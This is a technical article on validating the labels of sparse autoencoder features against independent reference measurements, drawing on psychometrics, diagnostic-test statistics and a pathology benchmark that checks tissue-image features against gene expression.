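# Using independent measurements to check what a model's internal features mean

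## Features, labels and second measurements

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network turns each input, such as a sentence or an image, into long lists of numbers called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers search these numbers for patterns that stand for something a person would recognise, and give each pattern a short description, such as "plural nouns", "legal terminology" or "deception". A direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as standing for one thing is called a feature, and its description is called a label.

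A label is a hypothesis about what a feature means, usually based only on the inputs that activate the feature most. In some fields, researchers can also compare the feature with a measurement from another source. Whether this comparison can confirm or refute the label depends on the claim made in the label and on how independent the second measurement is of the original evidence.

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible under a microscope. A model converts each small square of the stained image, about a tenth of a millimetre across, into a list of numbers. Suppose one feature of this model is active on only some squares, and a researcher labels it "plasma cells", after the immune cells that produce antibodies. This example comes from *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which compared such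 features with gene activity in the same slices.

### How researchers find and name features

A single unit, one number in the list, often responds to several unrelated things, so it often doesn't correspond to a single feature. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, only a few directions are active on any one input, and the activations x are the sum of those directions, each multiplied by a strength.

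A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover this sum. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The result is a much longer list, z, with one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. The decoder multiplies z by another matrix and adds an offset, which gives x̂, an attempt to rebuild x. Training adjusts both matrices to make this quantity small, in the standard form that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out:

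‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the error in rebuilding x. The other term, the sparsity penalty, is the total activity in z multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy of x less accurate. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. After training, each column of the decoder matrix gives the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z gives that feature's activity on a given input. Vilars and colleagues gave each tissue SAE eight features for every number in the model's list, and allowed an average of 64 to be active per square. The SAE is trained without labels such as "plasma cell", so researchers have to name the features afterwards.

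With a probe, the researcher chooses the label first. To find a feature for plasma cells, they collect squares with and without the cells and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart using the model's activations. If the classifier is a weighted sum, its weights define a direction, and that direction is a feature that already has a label. But a probe can combine small amounts of information from many directions. As Vilars and colleagues point out, predicting a cell's marker genes from the activations does not show that any single unit in the model tracks the cell.

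SAE features need a separate labelling step. A person can label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), dictionaries typically hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many to inspect by hand. Language models therefore do most of the labelling. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, one language model reads passages that strongly activate the feature, with the activating words marked, and writes an explanation that serves as the label. A judge, also a language model, then receives the explanation and 14 unmarked passages, ten random and four that activate the feature, and predicts which ones will activate it. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

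*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports clearly better scores when the explaining model sees examples from the whole range of a feature's activity, not just the top. In the tissue case, the most active squares might be full of plasma cells while the moderately active ones contain other immune cells, which a researcher who looked only at the top would miss.

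Most features have no known correct interpretation to check against. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, worked around this on one small language task by building a reference dictionary from the concepts they knew the task required. This is possible only when someone already knows the relevant concepts.

### Three things a label can mean

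A researcher who labels a feature "plasma cells" may mean that the feature's activity correlates with plasma cells in the tissue, that the model represents plasma cells, or that the model uses information about plasma cells to produce its output. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity with brain signals. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that also apply to artificial networks.

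**Association** is the weakest claim. Pohl and colleagues call the relevant quantity sensitivity and define it as I(s;r)/H(s). Here s is the thing in the world, r is the internal signal, H(s) is the uncertainty about s, and I(s;r) is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing r. A value of 1 means an observer could determine s from r without error. The evidence comes from comparing the feature's activity with a record of where the plasma cells are, over many inputs.

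**Representation** requires more, because plasma cells often sit among other immune cells, and a feature that responds to immune cells in general would also show a good association with plasma cells. Such a feature lacks specificity, which is the degree to which a feature follows the thing named in its label rather than things that tend to occur with it. (Pohl and colleagues use "specificity" for a different quantity, the share of the signal's variation that s explains.) Their example is a brain signal for the ripeness of apples. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red, a signal for colour will look like a signal for ripeness. Adding a variety that can be ripe and green lets the researcher test whether the signal still carries information about ripeness among apples of one colour, and whether colour still affects the signal among equally ripe apples.

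The same design works for tissue. The researcher finds squares with similar numbers of other immune cells but different numbers of plasma cells, and the reverse. This controls only for the confounders the researcher thought to include, and the result looks just as good when there is one that nobody measured.

The claim that a model uses a feature is causal, so correlation alone cannot establish it. The standard test is ablation, removing the feature's contribution during a run and seeing what changes in the output. If a diagnosis built on the tissue model stays the same without the "plasma cells" feature, the diagnosis did not depend on that feature, at least when the rest of the network could compensate for its removal.

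Philosophers often define representation partly by use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it represents only the streets, because its owner uses it to navigate them. Pohl and colleagues also expect a representation to be used downstream. It is still useful to separate the claim that a feature carries certain information from the claim that the model uses it, because evidence for one can be strong while evidence for the other is missing.

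Experiments have shown that the information a probe can read from a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers split a model's activations into SAE features and separated those used by both the probe and the model from those used only by the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than ablating equally large sets of probe-only or random features. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, researchers could flip the answer by swapping activations from which a probe recovered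 little information about the count.

Even a correct label may describe only what activates a feature or only how the feature affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about cats and pushes the model towards affectionate wording. Someone who studied the inputs would call it a cat feature, and someone who studied the outputs would call it a cuteness feature.

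### How far a check stands from the original evidence

A channel is a way of measuring a state, with its own instrument and sources of error. The activity of the "plasma cells" feature is one channel for the presence of plasma cells. A researcher checks the feature's label against a second channel, called the reference, which may also contain errors. Common checks differ considerably in how much they rely on the evidence that produced the label.

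| Check | What carries over | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Model, SAE, type of input | The particular passages or images |
| Another language-model judge | Model, SAE, the examples it reads | The reader |
| Another training seed | Model, training data, method | The random starting point of the SAE |
| Human annotation | The input itself | A reader who works without the feature |
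| A different physical measurement | The piece of tissue | The instrument and the quantity it records |
| An intervention | Model and feature | A deliberate change, with the output as the result |

The top three rows mostly test repeatability. They can expose a careless label or an accident of training. Failing them is a much stronger reason to doubt a label than passing them is to trust it.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on language models whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers, then ran the usual labelling procedure. It scored labels by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores came close to those for properly trained models. The features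 of the randomized networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words. A label that names such a word is accurate and predicts well where the feature will respond in new passages, although the network has learned nothing. A score on held-out passages is therefore a fair test of whether a feature is associated with something visible in the text, but a poor test of anything beyond that.

The score also does not detect overlap between features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" alone named 101 features, spread over 18 layers of two models, and the experts' notes showed that some were active mainly in algebra or in scientific writing. Two features with the same label and the same pattern of activity on the test passages must get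 the same score, so the score cannot show that a label distinguishes one feature from its neighbours. Similarly, the label "plasma cells" could score well on a feature for immune cells in general if the test squares rarely contain one without the other.

Kim and colleagues' tool relies on agreement between several language models that label the same feature, much as social scientists have several people code the same interview. They concede that the models may agree because they share biases, and they add several scoring methods as a safeguard. But all the models still read the same activating examples, so if those examples show plasma cells among many other cells, several models may choose the same wrong label.

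An SAE starts from random numbers, so training it again with a different seed can yield different features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should measure this routinely. They pair each feature of one SAE with a feature of another to get the best overall match, then average the similarity of the paired directions. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average correlation between runs was about 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

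That figure sounds better than those in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which found that two runs on the same small model shared 42% of their features and two runs on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Much of the difference probably comes from how matches are counted. Paulo and Belrose accept a pair only if its encoder and decoder directions both reach a similarity of 0.7, whereas an average can be fairly high even when many pairs fall below that threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each type of SAE.

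In a later paper, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. A feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average, but most features recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information the model needed to predict text. The unstable ones fell within a region of activation space that was itself reproducible, and each run seemed to divide that region into different features.

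Reproducibility also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For one type of SAE, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction quality was already near the reference at the smaller sizes. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's activations well using features that another run would not find.

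Song and colleagues give a reason to treat consistency as more than repeatability. In artificial data, where they knew the true features, runs that agreed with one another also tended to recover those features. But a feature that every run recovers can still be mislabelled. If plasma cells and their neighbours appear together throughout the training slides, runs with different seeds all train on the same mixture, and the blended feature may come back each time with the same mistaken label. Runs can also disagree while recovering the true features well. When the SAE had more features than the artificial data required, it recovered the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, while separate runs matched each other at only 0.77.

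A pathologist who marks plasma cells on the same squares, without seeing the feature's activity, provides a second measurement that draws on knowledge from outside the model. But the pathologist and the model both work from the same stained image, and a cell whose appearance misleads the model may also mislead the pathologist. Their errors are then not independent, because even among squares with the same true contents, a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

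Measuring gene activity avoids that problem. Plasma cells have characteristic marker genes, including MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1, and an instrument can record where in the slice the RNA copies of these genes lie. The instrument has faults of its own, but they have little to do with how a cell looks under the stain. Vilars and colleagues kept the gene data out of the training of both the image model and the SAE, so training on that data could not explain a match.

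Intervention is in the last row of the table because it addresses a different question from the rows above. Ablating the feature can show that a diagnosis depends on it, but not that its label is correct, since the result would be the same if the label were "inflamed tissue". Success at editing a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones either. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values or could move only a limited distance from them. In a test of targeted edits to a language model's answers, these SAEs scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for SAEs with ordinary training.

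## When agreement between two measurements supports a label

Agreement between a feature and a reference measurement supports the feature's label only to the extent that the two would agree less if the label were wrong. How much less depends heavily on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 transcripts of conversations with a language model, and the model deceives the user in 100 of them. A feature labelled "deception" is active on 80 of those 100 and on 45 (5%) of the 900 honest ones. Of the 125 transcripts it flags, 64% are therefore deceptive. The researchers then add a second measurement with the same error rates.

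If the errors are independent, the second channel confirms 80% of the feature's 80 correct alarms, which is 64, but only 5% of its 45 false ones, which is about 2. A transcript that both channels flag is then deceptive about 97% of the time. If both channels instead raise the same 45 false alarms, perhaps because both respond to any talk of secrets, but still miss deceptive transcripts independently, they both flag 64 deceptive transcripts and the same 45 honest ones. The figure then falls to about 59%. This is worse than using the feature alone, because requiring both alarms loses 16 deceptive transcripts and removes no false alarms.

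The second alarm multiplies the odds of deception by a ratio. The top of the ratio is the chance of a second alarm when the feature has flagged a deceptive transcript, and the bottom is the same chance when it has flagged an honest one. With independent errors the ratio is 0.8/0.05, or 16. With identical false alarms it is 0.8/1, so the second alarm counts slightly against deception. Most real pairs of channels lie somewhere in between:

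| Correlation between false alarms | Honest transcripts that both flag | Share of joint alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 86% |
| 0.56 | 26 | 71% |
| 1 | 45 | 59% |

The overall rate of agreement is a poor way to tell which row applies. The two channels agree on 88% of all transcripts when their errors are independent and on 97% when their false alarms are identical, although their joint alarms are much less trustworthy in the second case.

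The two middle values are close to correlations that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured between language models acting as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, though their figures cover all errors, not just false alarms. Ten small open-weight judges compared pairs of answers for which the better answer was known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

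Strong judges from different companies shared errors about as much as those from the same company, whereas a strong judge and a small one had an error correlation of only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. Changing the type of judge may not prevent shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of AI judge.

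Two channels with different designs still have correlated errors if some cases are harder than others for both, as mild infections are for most medical tests. Researchers can measure this correlation directly only on cases where they already know the truth.

### References that contain errors

An imperfect reference also distorts the scores of good features. Suppose a perfect feature, active on exactly the 100 deceptive transcripts, is scored against the second channel as if that channel were the truth. The channel flags 80 of those 100 transcripts, so the feature's precision appears to be 80%. The channel flags 125 transcripts in total, so the feature's recall appears to be 64%. The flawed feature that shares the channel's 45 false alarms matches 109 of the 125 and scores 87% on both measures, which ranks it above the perfect feature.

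Medical researchers face this problem whenever they compare a new test with a standard test that makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that under certain conditions researchers can estimate both tests' error rates without knowing who is ill. To do this, they must give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease.

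Let θ be the share of a population that has the disease, α₁ and α₂ the false-alarm rates of the two tests, and β₁ and β₂ the rates at which they miss cases. If the errors are independent, the share of people who test positive on both is

θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂

Similar equations give the shares for the other three combinations of results. The four shares add up to 1, so each population supplies three separate equations, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns: four error rates, which the method assumes are the same in both populations, and two values of θ. If the two values of θ were equal, the second population would only repeat the equations of the first.

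Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the disease rate was 2.7% in the schools and 72% in the sanatorium, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These miss rates are close to the 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively, found in a separate group of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture.

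The equations also have a second solution in which ill and healthy people are swapped, so the researcher has to assume that the standard test is better than guessing. Independence is a more demanding assumption, which Hui and Walter consider reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Both tests in their own example rely on swelling on the arm, so they fit this description badly. The culture results support the estimated rates of missed cases, but they cannot be used to check the false alarms.

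Correlated errors can make these estimates wrong. Suppose we add a second set of transcripts, half of them deceptive, and the two channels' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5. Solving the six equations gives the correct detection rate, 80%, but a false-alarm rate of 1.8% instead of 5%. The estimated number of deceptive transcripts in the original thousand rises from 100 to 136, because the method counts many of the shared false alarms as true cases. This wrong solution still fits the data exactly. More sets of transcripts would not expose the mistake as long as the channels behaved the same way in each. Detecting it requires a third channel with different errors, or some cases whose true state is known.

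A weaker correlation biases the estimates less. At 0.2, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 3.7% and 115 deceptive transcripts. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) likewise found in simulations that the bias was generally small when a shared influence on two tests was moderate, and that adding a term for the correlation worked well when bias did appear. With only two channels, the six equations can't also determine this term, so the researcher has to get information about it from elsewhere.

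### Noise, and agreement with the wrong thing

Many references give a quantity, such as a count of gene copies, and researchers compare it with a feature by correlation. Random noise in either measurement lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of each measurement's variation that is not noise. Researchers often estimate reliability by repeating a measurement and correlating the two sets of results.

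Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, reanalysed a data set from the 1930s in which schoolchildren's courtesy was scored by peer ratings and by a word-association test. The ratings had a reliability of 0.82 and the test only 0.28. With that much noise, the two scores could not have correlated above 0.48 even if both measured the same trait. The observed correlation was 0.13. Dividing by 0.48 to correct for noise gives an estimated true correlation of 0.27, which is still low, so noise was only part of the problem.

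The formula assumes that the noise in the two channels is unrelated. Shared noise raises the correlation instead. The correction also depends on a sound estimate of reliability. Without one, researchers can blame almost any poor result on the reference. A current dispute in brain imaging is partly about how noisy the reference is.

Noise can make the wrong label look better than the right one. Suppose a tissue feature has a true correlation of 0.8 with plasma cells and 0.6 with immune cells in general. If the gene readings have a reliability of 0.4 for plasma cells and 0.9 for immune cells, and the feature has no noise, the observed correlations are 0.51 and 0.57. A researcher who picked the label with the higher observed correlation would choose "immune cells".

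Campbell and Fiske compare a measure with its rivals by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and putting all the correlations into one table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, which is called convergent validity. Measures of different traits should correlate less, which is called discriminant validity. For example, a measure of courtesy should correlate more with another method's measure of courtesy than with a measure of honesty, whether the honesty measure comes from the other method or its own. The traits should also be related to one another in roughly the same pattern whichever methods are used.

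Two different traits measured by the same method often correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods. In a study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of either one. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel scores evidently reflected something about running in wheels as well as hunger or thirst. Campbell and Fiske call this effect method variance, and they found it in most of the data they examined.

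A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with measures of something else. Three parts of a well-known test of social intelligence correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with tests of general mental alertness in other formats at 0.29 to 0.40. These results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait.

An equivalent table for the tissue feature would include features for several cell types and gene readings for each. Vilars and colleagues penalize poor specificity in their pathology benchmark. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It scores how well the best feature matches each known concept, and separately scores whether that feature is selective for one concept.

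Few features have been fully compared in this way. *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, has a table for comparing two SAE seeds, probes and an analysis of the model's weights, but can fill in only the comparison between seeds. It also points out that a "deception" feature should stay inactive on sarcasm and fiction, which researchers rarely check.

### When no reference is good enough

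For some labels, no single measurement is an acceptable reference. Psychologists have long had this problem with traits such as anxiety, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call constructs. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, they proposed judging a test of a construct by a pattern of predictions, drawn from a theory of what the trait should correlate with, what it should not correlate with, and what should change it. They call this set of connections a nomological network.

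In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, it also correlates at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking. It has almost no correlation with vocational aims or social class. We would expect all of these results if the test measured anxiety, but some of them should have been different if it measured academic ambition.

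This approach treats the reference as fallible too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a written test disagreed with this rating, it would not be obvious that the test was wrong. When a predicted correlation is missing, the error may be in the test, the reference or the theory of the trait, and one correlation is not enough to tell which.

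A new measure can eventually replace the reference that first supported it. People initially trusted the thermometer because it roughly matched how hot things felt. It then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material, and physicists later explained why mercury expands. When a thermometer and touch disagree, people now trust the thermometer. A feature could in principle replace human annotation in the same way, but only if it allowed many successful predictions that the annotation did not.

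Cronbach and Meehl also suggest stating how much of a measure reflects the construct, since it is seldom all or none. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, at least 36% is probably relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%, though the lower limit is tentative because the test and the task may share something other than creativity.

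The main weakness of the approach is that a researcher with a vague enough theory can explain away any failed prediction. Cronbach and Meehl answer that the theory must be public and specific enough for others to reject, and that repeated negative results count against the claim. A label such as "deception" needs the same treatment, and before running the test, researchers should write down which results would refute it.

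### The best match among thousands of features

Researchers often search a whole SAE dictionary for the feature that best matches a reference, and a large enough search will always find one that appears to match. If 16,384 features had no connection with plasma cells, about 819 would still pass the usual 5% test of significance. Assuming the features are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best match would typically show a correlation of about 0.4 with 100 tissue squares, or about 0.13 with 1,000.

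The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one part of the data and measure its agreement on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks features by their association with a physical property on one set of particle events, retests the leading candidates on a separate set, and then compares them with matched controls. In pathology, the two parts should come from different patients, because neighbouring squares of one slide resemble each other.

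Researchers who want to keep many features can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they report. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts m features from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong if none existed. For a target rate q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m and keeps the first k features. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in a particular positive way, which is doubtful for SAE features. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) offers a method that allows any form of dependence and limits the probability of false discoveries reaching a chosen number.

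Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to look for features related to the sentiment of film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE on a small language model and generated an artificial copy of each. The copies are meant to correlate with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no extra information about sentiment. A classifier then receives the originals and copies together, and each feature's score is the original's weight minus its copy's.

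An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a wide margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones win by that margin. With a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features, so at most 11 other features had lost to their copies by the same margin.

The 10% is an average over repeated studies, so it does not guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 are false. It also depends on how realistic the copies are, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, although SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. The paper describes the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can miss the threshold because its association is weak. The starting selection of the most active features may also have excluded rare ones that follow sentiment closely.

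In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera controlled false discoveries using ablation results instead of correlations. On a task where the language model GPT-2 small must identify who receives something in a sentence, the procedure selected 6 of 89 candidate features. A method using knockoffs drawn from a normal distribution selected none on the same data.

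These procedures protect against coincidence, but not against a confounder or an error that the feature shares with the reference. A correlation caused by either will reappear in new patients and persist after any correction for the size of the search.

A real association can also be weak evidence of what the feature does in the model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each feature with the next word, or piece of a word, that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. On separate text, the researchers then ablated the features with the strongest associations. For 45% of those they could evaluate, ablation harmed prediction of the labelled word more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The association was therefore informative, but the ablation test gave no support to more than half of the labels evaluated.

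Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from a model completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Their statistical search, with Benjamini-Hochberg correction, selected 39 features. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

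## Tissue-image features checked against gene expression

BioScore, a benchmark built by Vilars and colleagues, uses gene activity to check the features of 11 image models. Each model receives only squares of the stained slide. An instrument called Xenium records the location of each transcript (an RNA copy of a gene) in the same tissue slice.

The benchmark covers 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, some healthy and some cancerous, divided into about 112,000 squares. For each cell type, the benchmark tests for a feature that is active where those cells are and inactive elsewhere. An earlier method, Network Dissection, similarly compared features with objects that people had outlined in photographs.

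### How BioScore matches features to cells

Vilars and colleagues first train an SAE for each image model on 1.29 million squares from 99 slides, without gene data. The SAEs have between 6,144 and 20,480 features, depending on the image model, and a larger SAE has more chances to produce a match by coincidence. To even this out, the researchers cluster features with similar decoder directions into 3,000 groups for every model. A group's activity on a square is its share of all the feature activity there. The grouping makes little difference, since no model's score changes by more than 0.008 without it.

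To map the cells, the researchers next define 52 cell identities, including 31 immune and 9 cancer identities, using marker genes from CellMarker, a database compiled from published studies. For every square, they divide each marker's count by the count expected from that gene's usual frequency and the total number of transcripts in the square. They average the base-2 logarithms of these ratios and set negative results to zero, so a score of 2 means that the markers are typically at four times their expected level. Adjusting for total transcripts matters because a crowded square contains more RNA of every kind and also looks different under the stain.

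Each identity is then matched with one group of features. BioScore is the group's correlation with the identity's map, minus a penalty for poor specificity. The penalty is a test of discriminant validity.

The penalty has to allow for the fact that cell types occur together. Suppose a group follows its own identity with a correlation of 0.6 and the rest of its activity is unrelated noise. With all quantities scaled to a standard deviation of 1, its activity is 0.6 times the identity's score plus noise. If the identity correlates at 0.5 with a neighbouring cell type, the group should correlate with that neighbour at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, because the noise adds nothing. In general, for a group g, its own identity s and a neighbour s′:

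expected correlation with neighbour = ρ(g,s) × ρ(s,s′)

Only a correlation above this floor counts against the group. If the group actually correlates with the neighbour at 0.45, the excess is 0.15. If it correlates at 0.20, there is no excess and no reward. BioScore squares the excesses, averages them over the other identities, takes the square root and multiplies by 3:

quality = ρ(g,s) − 3 × √(mean squared excess)

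A group that exceeded its floor by 0.15 for every other identity would have a quality of 0.6 − 0.45, or 0.15. If it did so for only one of 50 identities, the penalty would be about 0.06 and the quality 0.54. The formula therefore penalizes groups that are active everywhere heavily, but a group that fails to distinguish two particular cell types only lightly.

It can also penalize a good feature when the gene readings are noisy. For example, a group might follow the true number of plasma cells perfectly, while a neighbour has a true correlation of 0.5 with plasma cells. If only 60% of the variation in the plasma-cell reading is real, the reading correlates with the group at 0.77 and with the neighbour at 0.39. The floor is again 0.30. The group correlates with the neighbour at 0.5, so noise in the reference gives the group an excess of 0.20.

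### Which cells the models follow

A model's BioScore is its average quality over the identities, weighted so that the many immune cells do not dominate. The eight models trained on pathology images scored between 0.299 and 0.371, while three trained on ordinary images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. All 24 differences between a pathology model and an ordinary-image model were statistically significant, but the six best pathology models were within 0.017 of each other.

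The specificity penalty hardly affected this ranking, but it did change which groups matched which cells. Without the penalty, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 distinct groups, depending on the model, because some groups were the best match for several cell types. With it, they matched 46 to 51.

The averages conceal large differences between cell types. These are the mean correlations of the matched groups for six of them:

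| Cell identity | Pathology models | Ordinary-image models |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone-producing cells of the pancreas | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Antibody-secreting plasma cells | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Ovarian carcinoma cells | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| T cells | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| B cells | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mast cells | 0.03 | 0.03 |

No model had a group that followed mast cells, natural killer cells or two other immune types. Vilars and colleagues suggest that many immune cells are too small and scattered to have much effect on the model's representation of a whole square. A weak gene signal would give the same result, so these failures do not show that the models lack the information.

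The researchers compared the ranking with that of a supervised probe, trained to predict each identity's map from the model's activations and tested on sections left out of its training. This was possible for 27 identities. The two methods put 50 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, a Kendall's τ of 0.82 (1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order). For individual cell types, they often disagreed about which pathology models were best, with a median rank correlation of only about 0.3. The probe uses the same activations and gene maps, so it cannot reveal errors in either.

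Results for individual cell types also varied more between training runs than overall scores did. Over five SAE seeds, the standard deviation of a model's overall score was at most 0.014. But for one pathology model, CHIEF, the match quality for pancreatic hormone cells ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, apparently because only some runs produced a feature dedicated to those cells. A researcher with only one SAE could reach the wrong conclusion about whether CHIEF represents them.

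The overall ranking does not require an SAE. Every pathology model still beat every ordinary-image model when the researchers replaced the feature groups with principal components, a standard way of summarizing the activations. The SAE matters more for labelling features. Virchow, the top-scoring model, had a feature group that matched pancreatic hormone cells with a quality of 0.69, while its best principal component reached 0.13.

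### Where the image and the reference overlap

The gene readings come from a separate instrument, but several steps in the benchmark make the comparison less independent. All 27 scored sections were among the 99 slides used to train the SAEs. This could not leak gene data, but the SAEs may have learned features that suit those particular slides. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the same features would track cells in new patients.

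BioScore also chooses the best of 3,000 groups and reports its quality on the same squares. Chance alone would produce only very weak matches if the 112,000 squares were independent, but neighbouring squares are similar, and 25 of the 52 identities have clear concentrations on only one section. For those 25, a feature that recognized something specific to one slide could be mistaken for a feature that recognized the cells. Choosing groups on some patients and scoring them on others would require more sections.

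The list of cell identities depends partly on the sections being scored. Vilars and colleagues kept only marker sets that showed a strong signal somewhere in those sections, and they merged sets whose maps were similar. One set of markers for mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, followed the ovarian cancer so closely that they dropped it in favour of the cancer markers. This is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but BioScore therefore cannot test whether the "ovarian carcinoma" group responds to mesothelial markers instead. It tests specificity only between cell types with distinguishable gene maps.

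A pathologist then checked that the gene maps made sense on the stained slides. This can catch bad gene readings, but it could also remove cases where the genes and the visible tissue really disagree, which are the most informative cases for testing a label.

Xenium measures only a chosen panel of genes, from about 280 to 5,000 depending on the section. No panel included the main markers for fibroblasts or liver cells, so BioScore could not test for those cell types. The sections come from *STHELAR, a multi-tissue dataset linking spatial transcriptomics and histology* (Giraud-Sauveur, Blampey and colleagues, 2026), which used software to align each image with its gene data and excluded a lung slide because the alignment was poor. Smaller misalignments in the remaining slides would lower the scores of good features.

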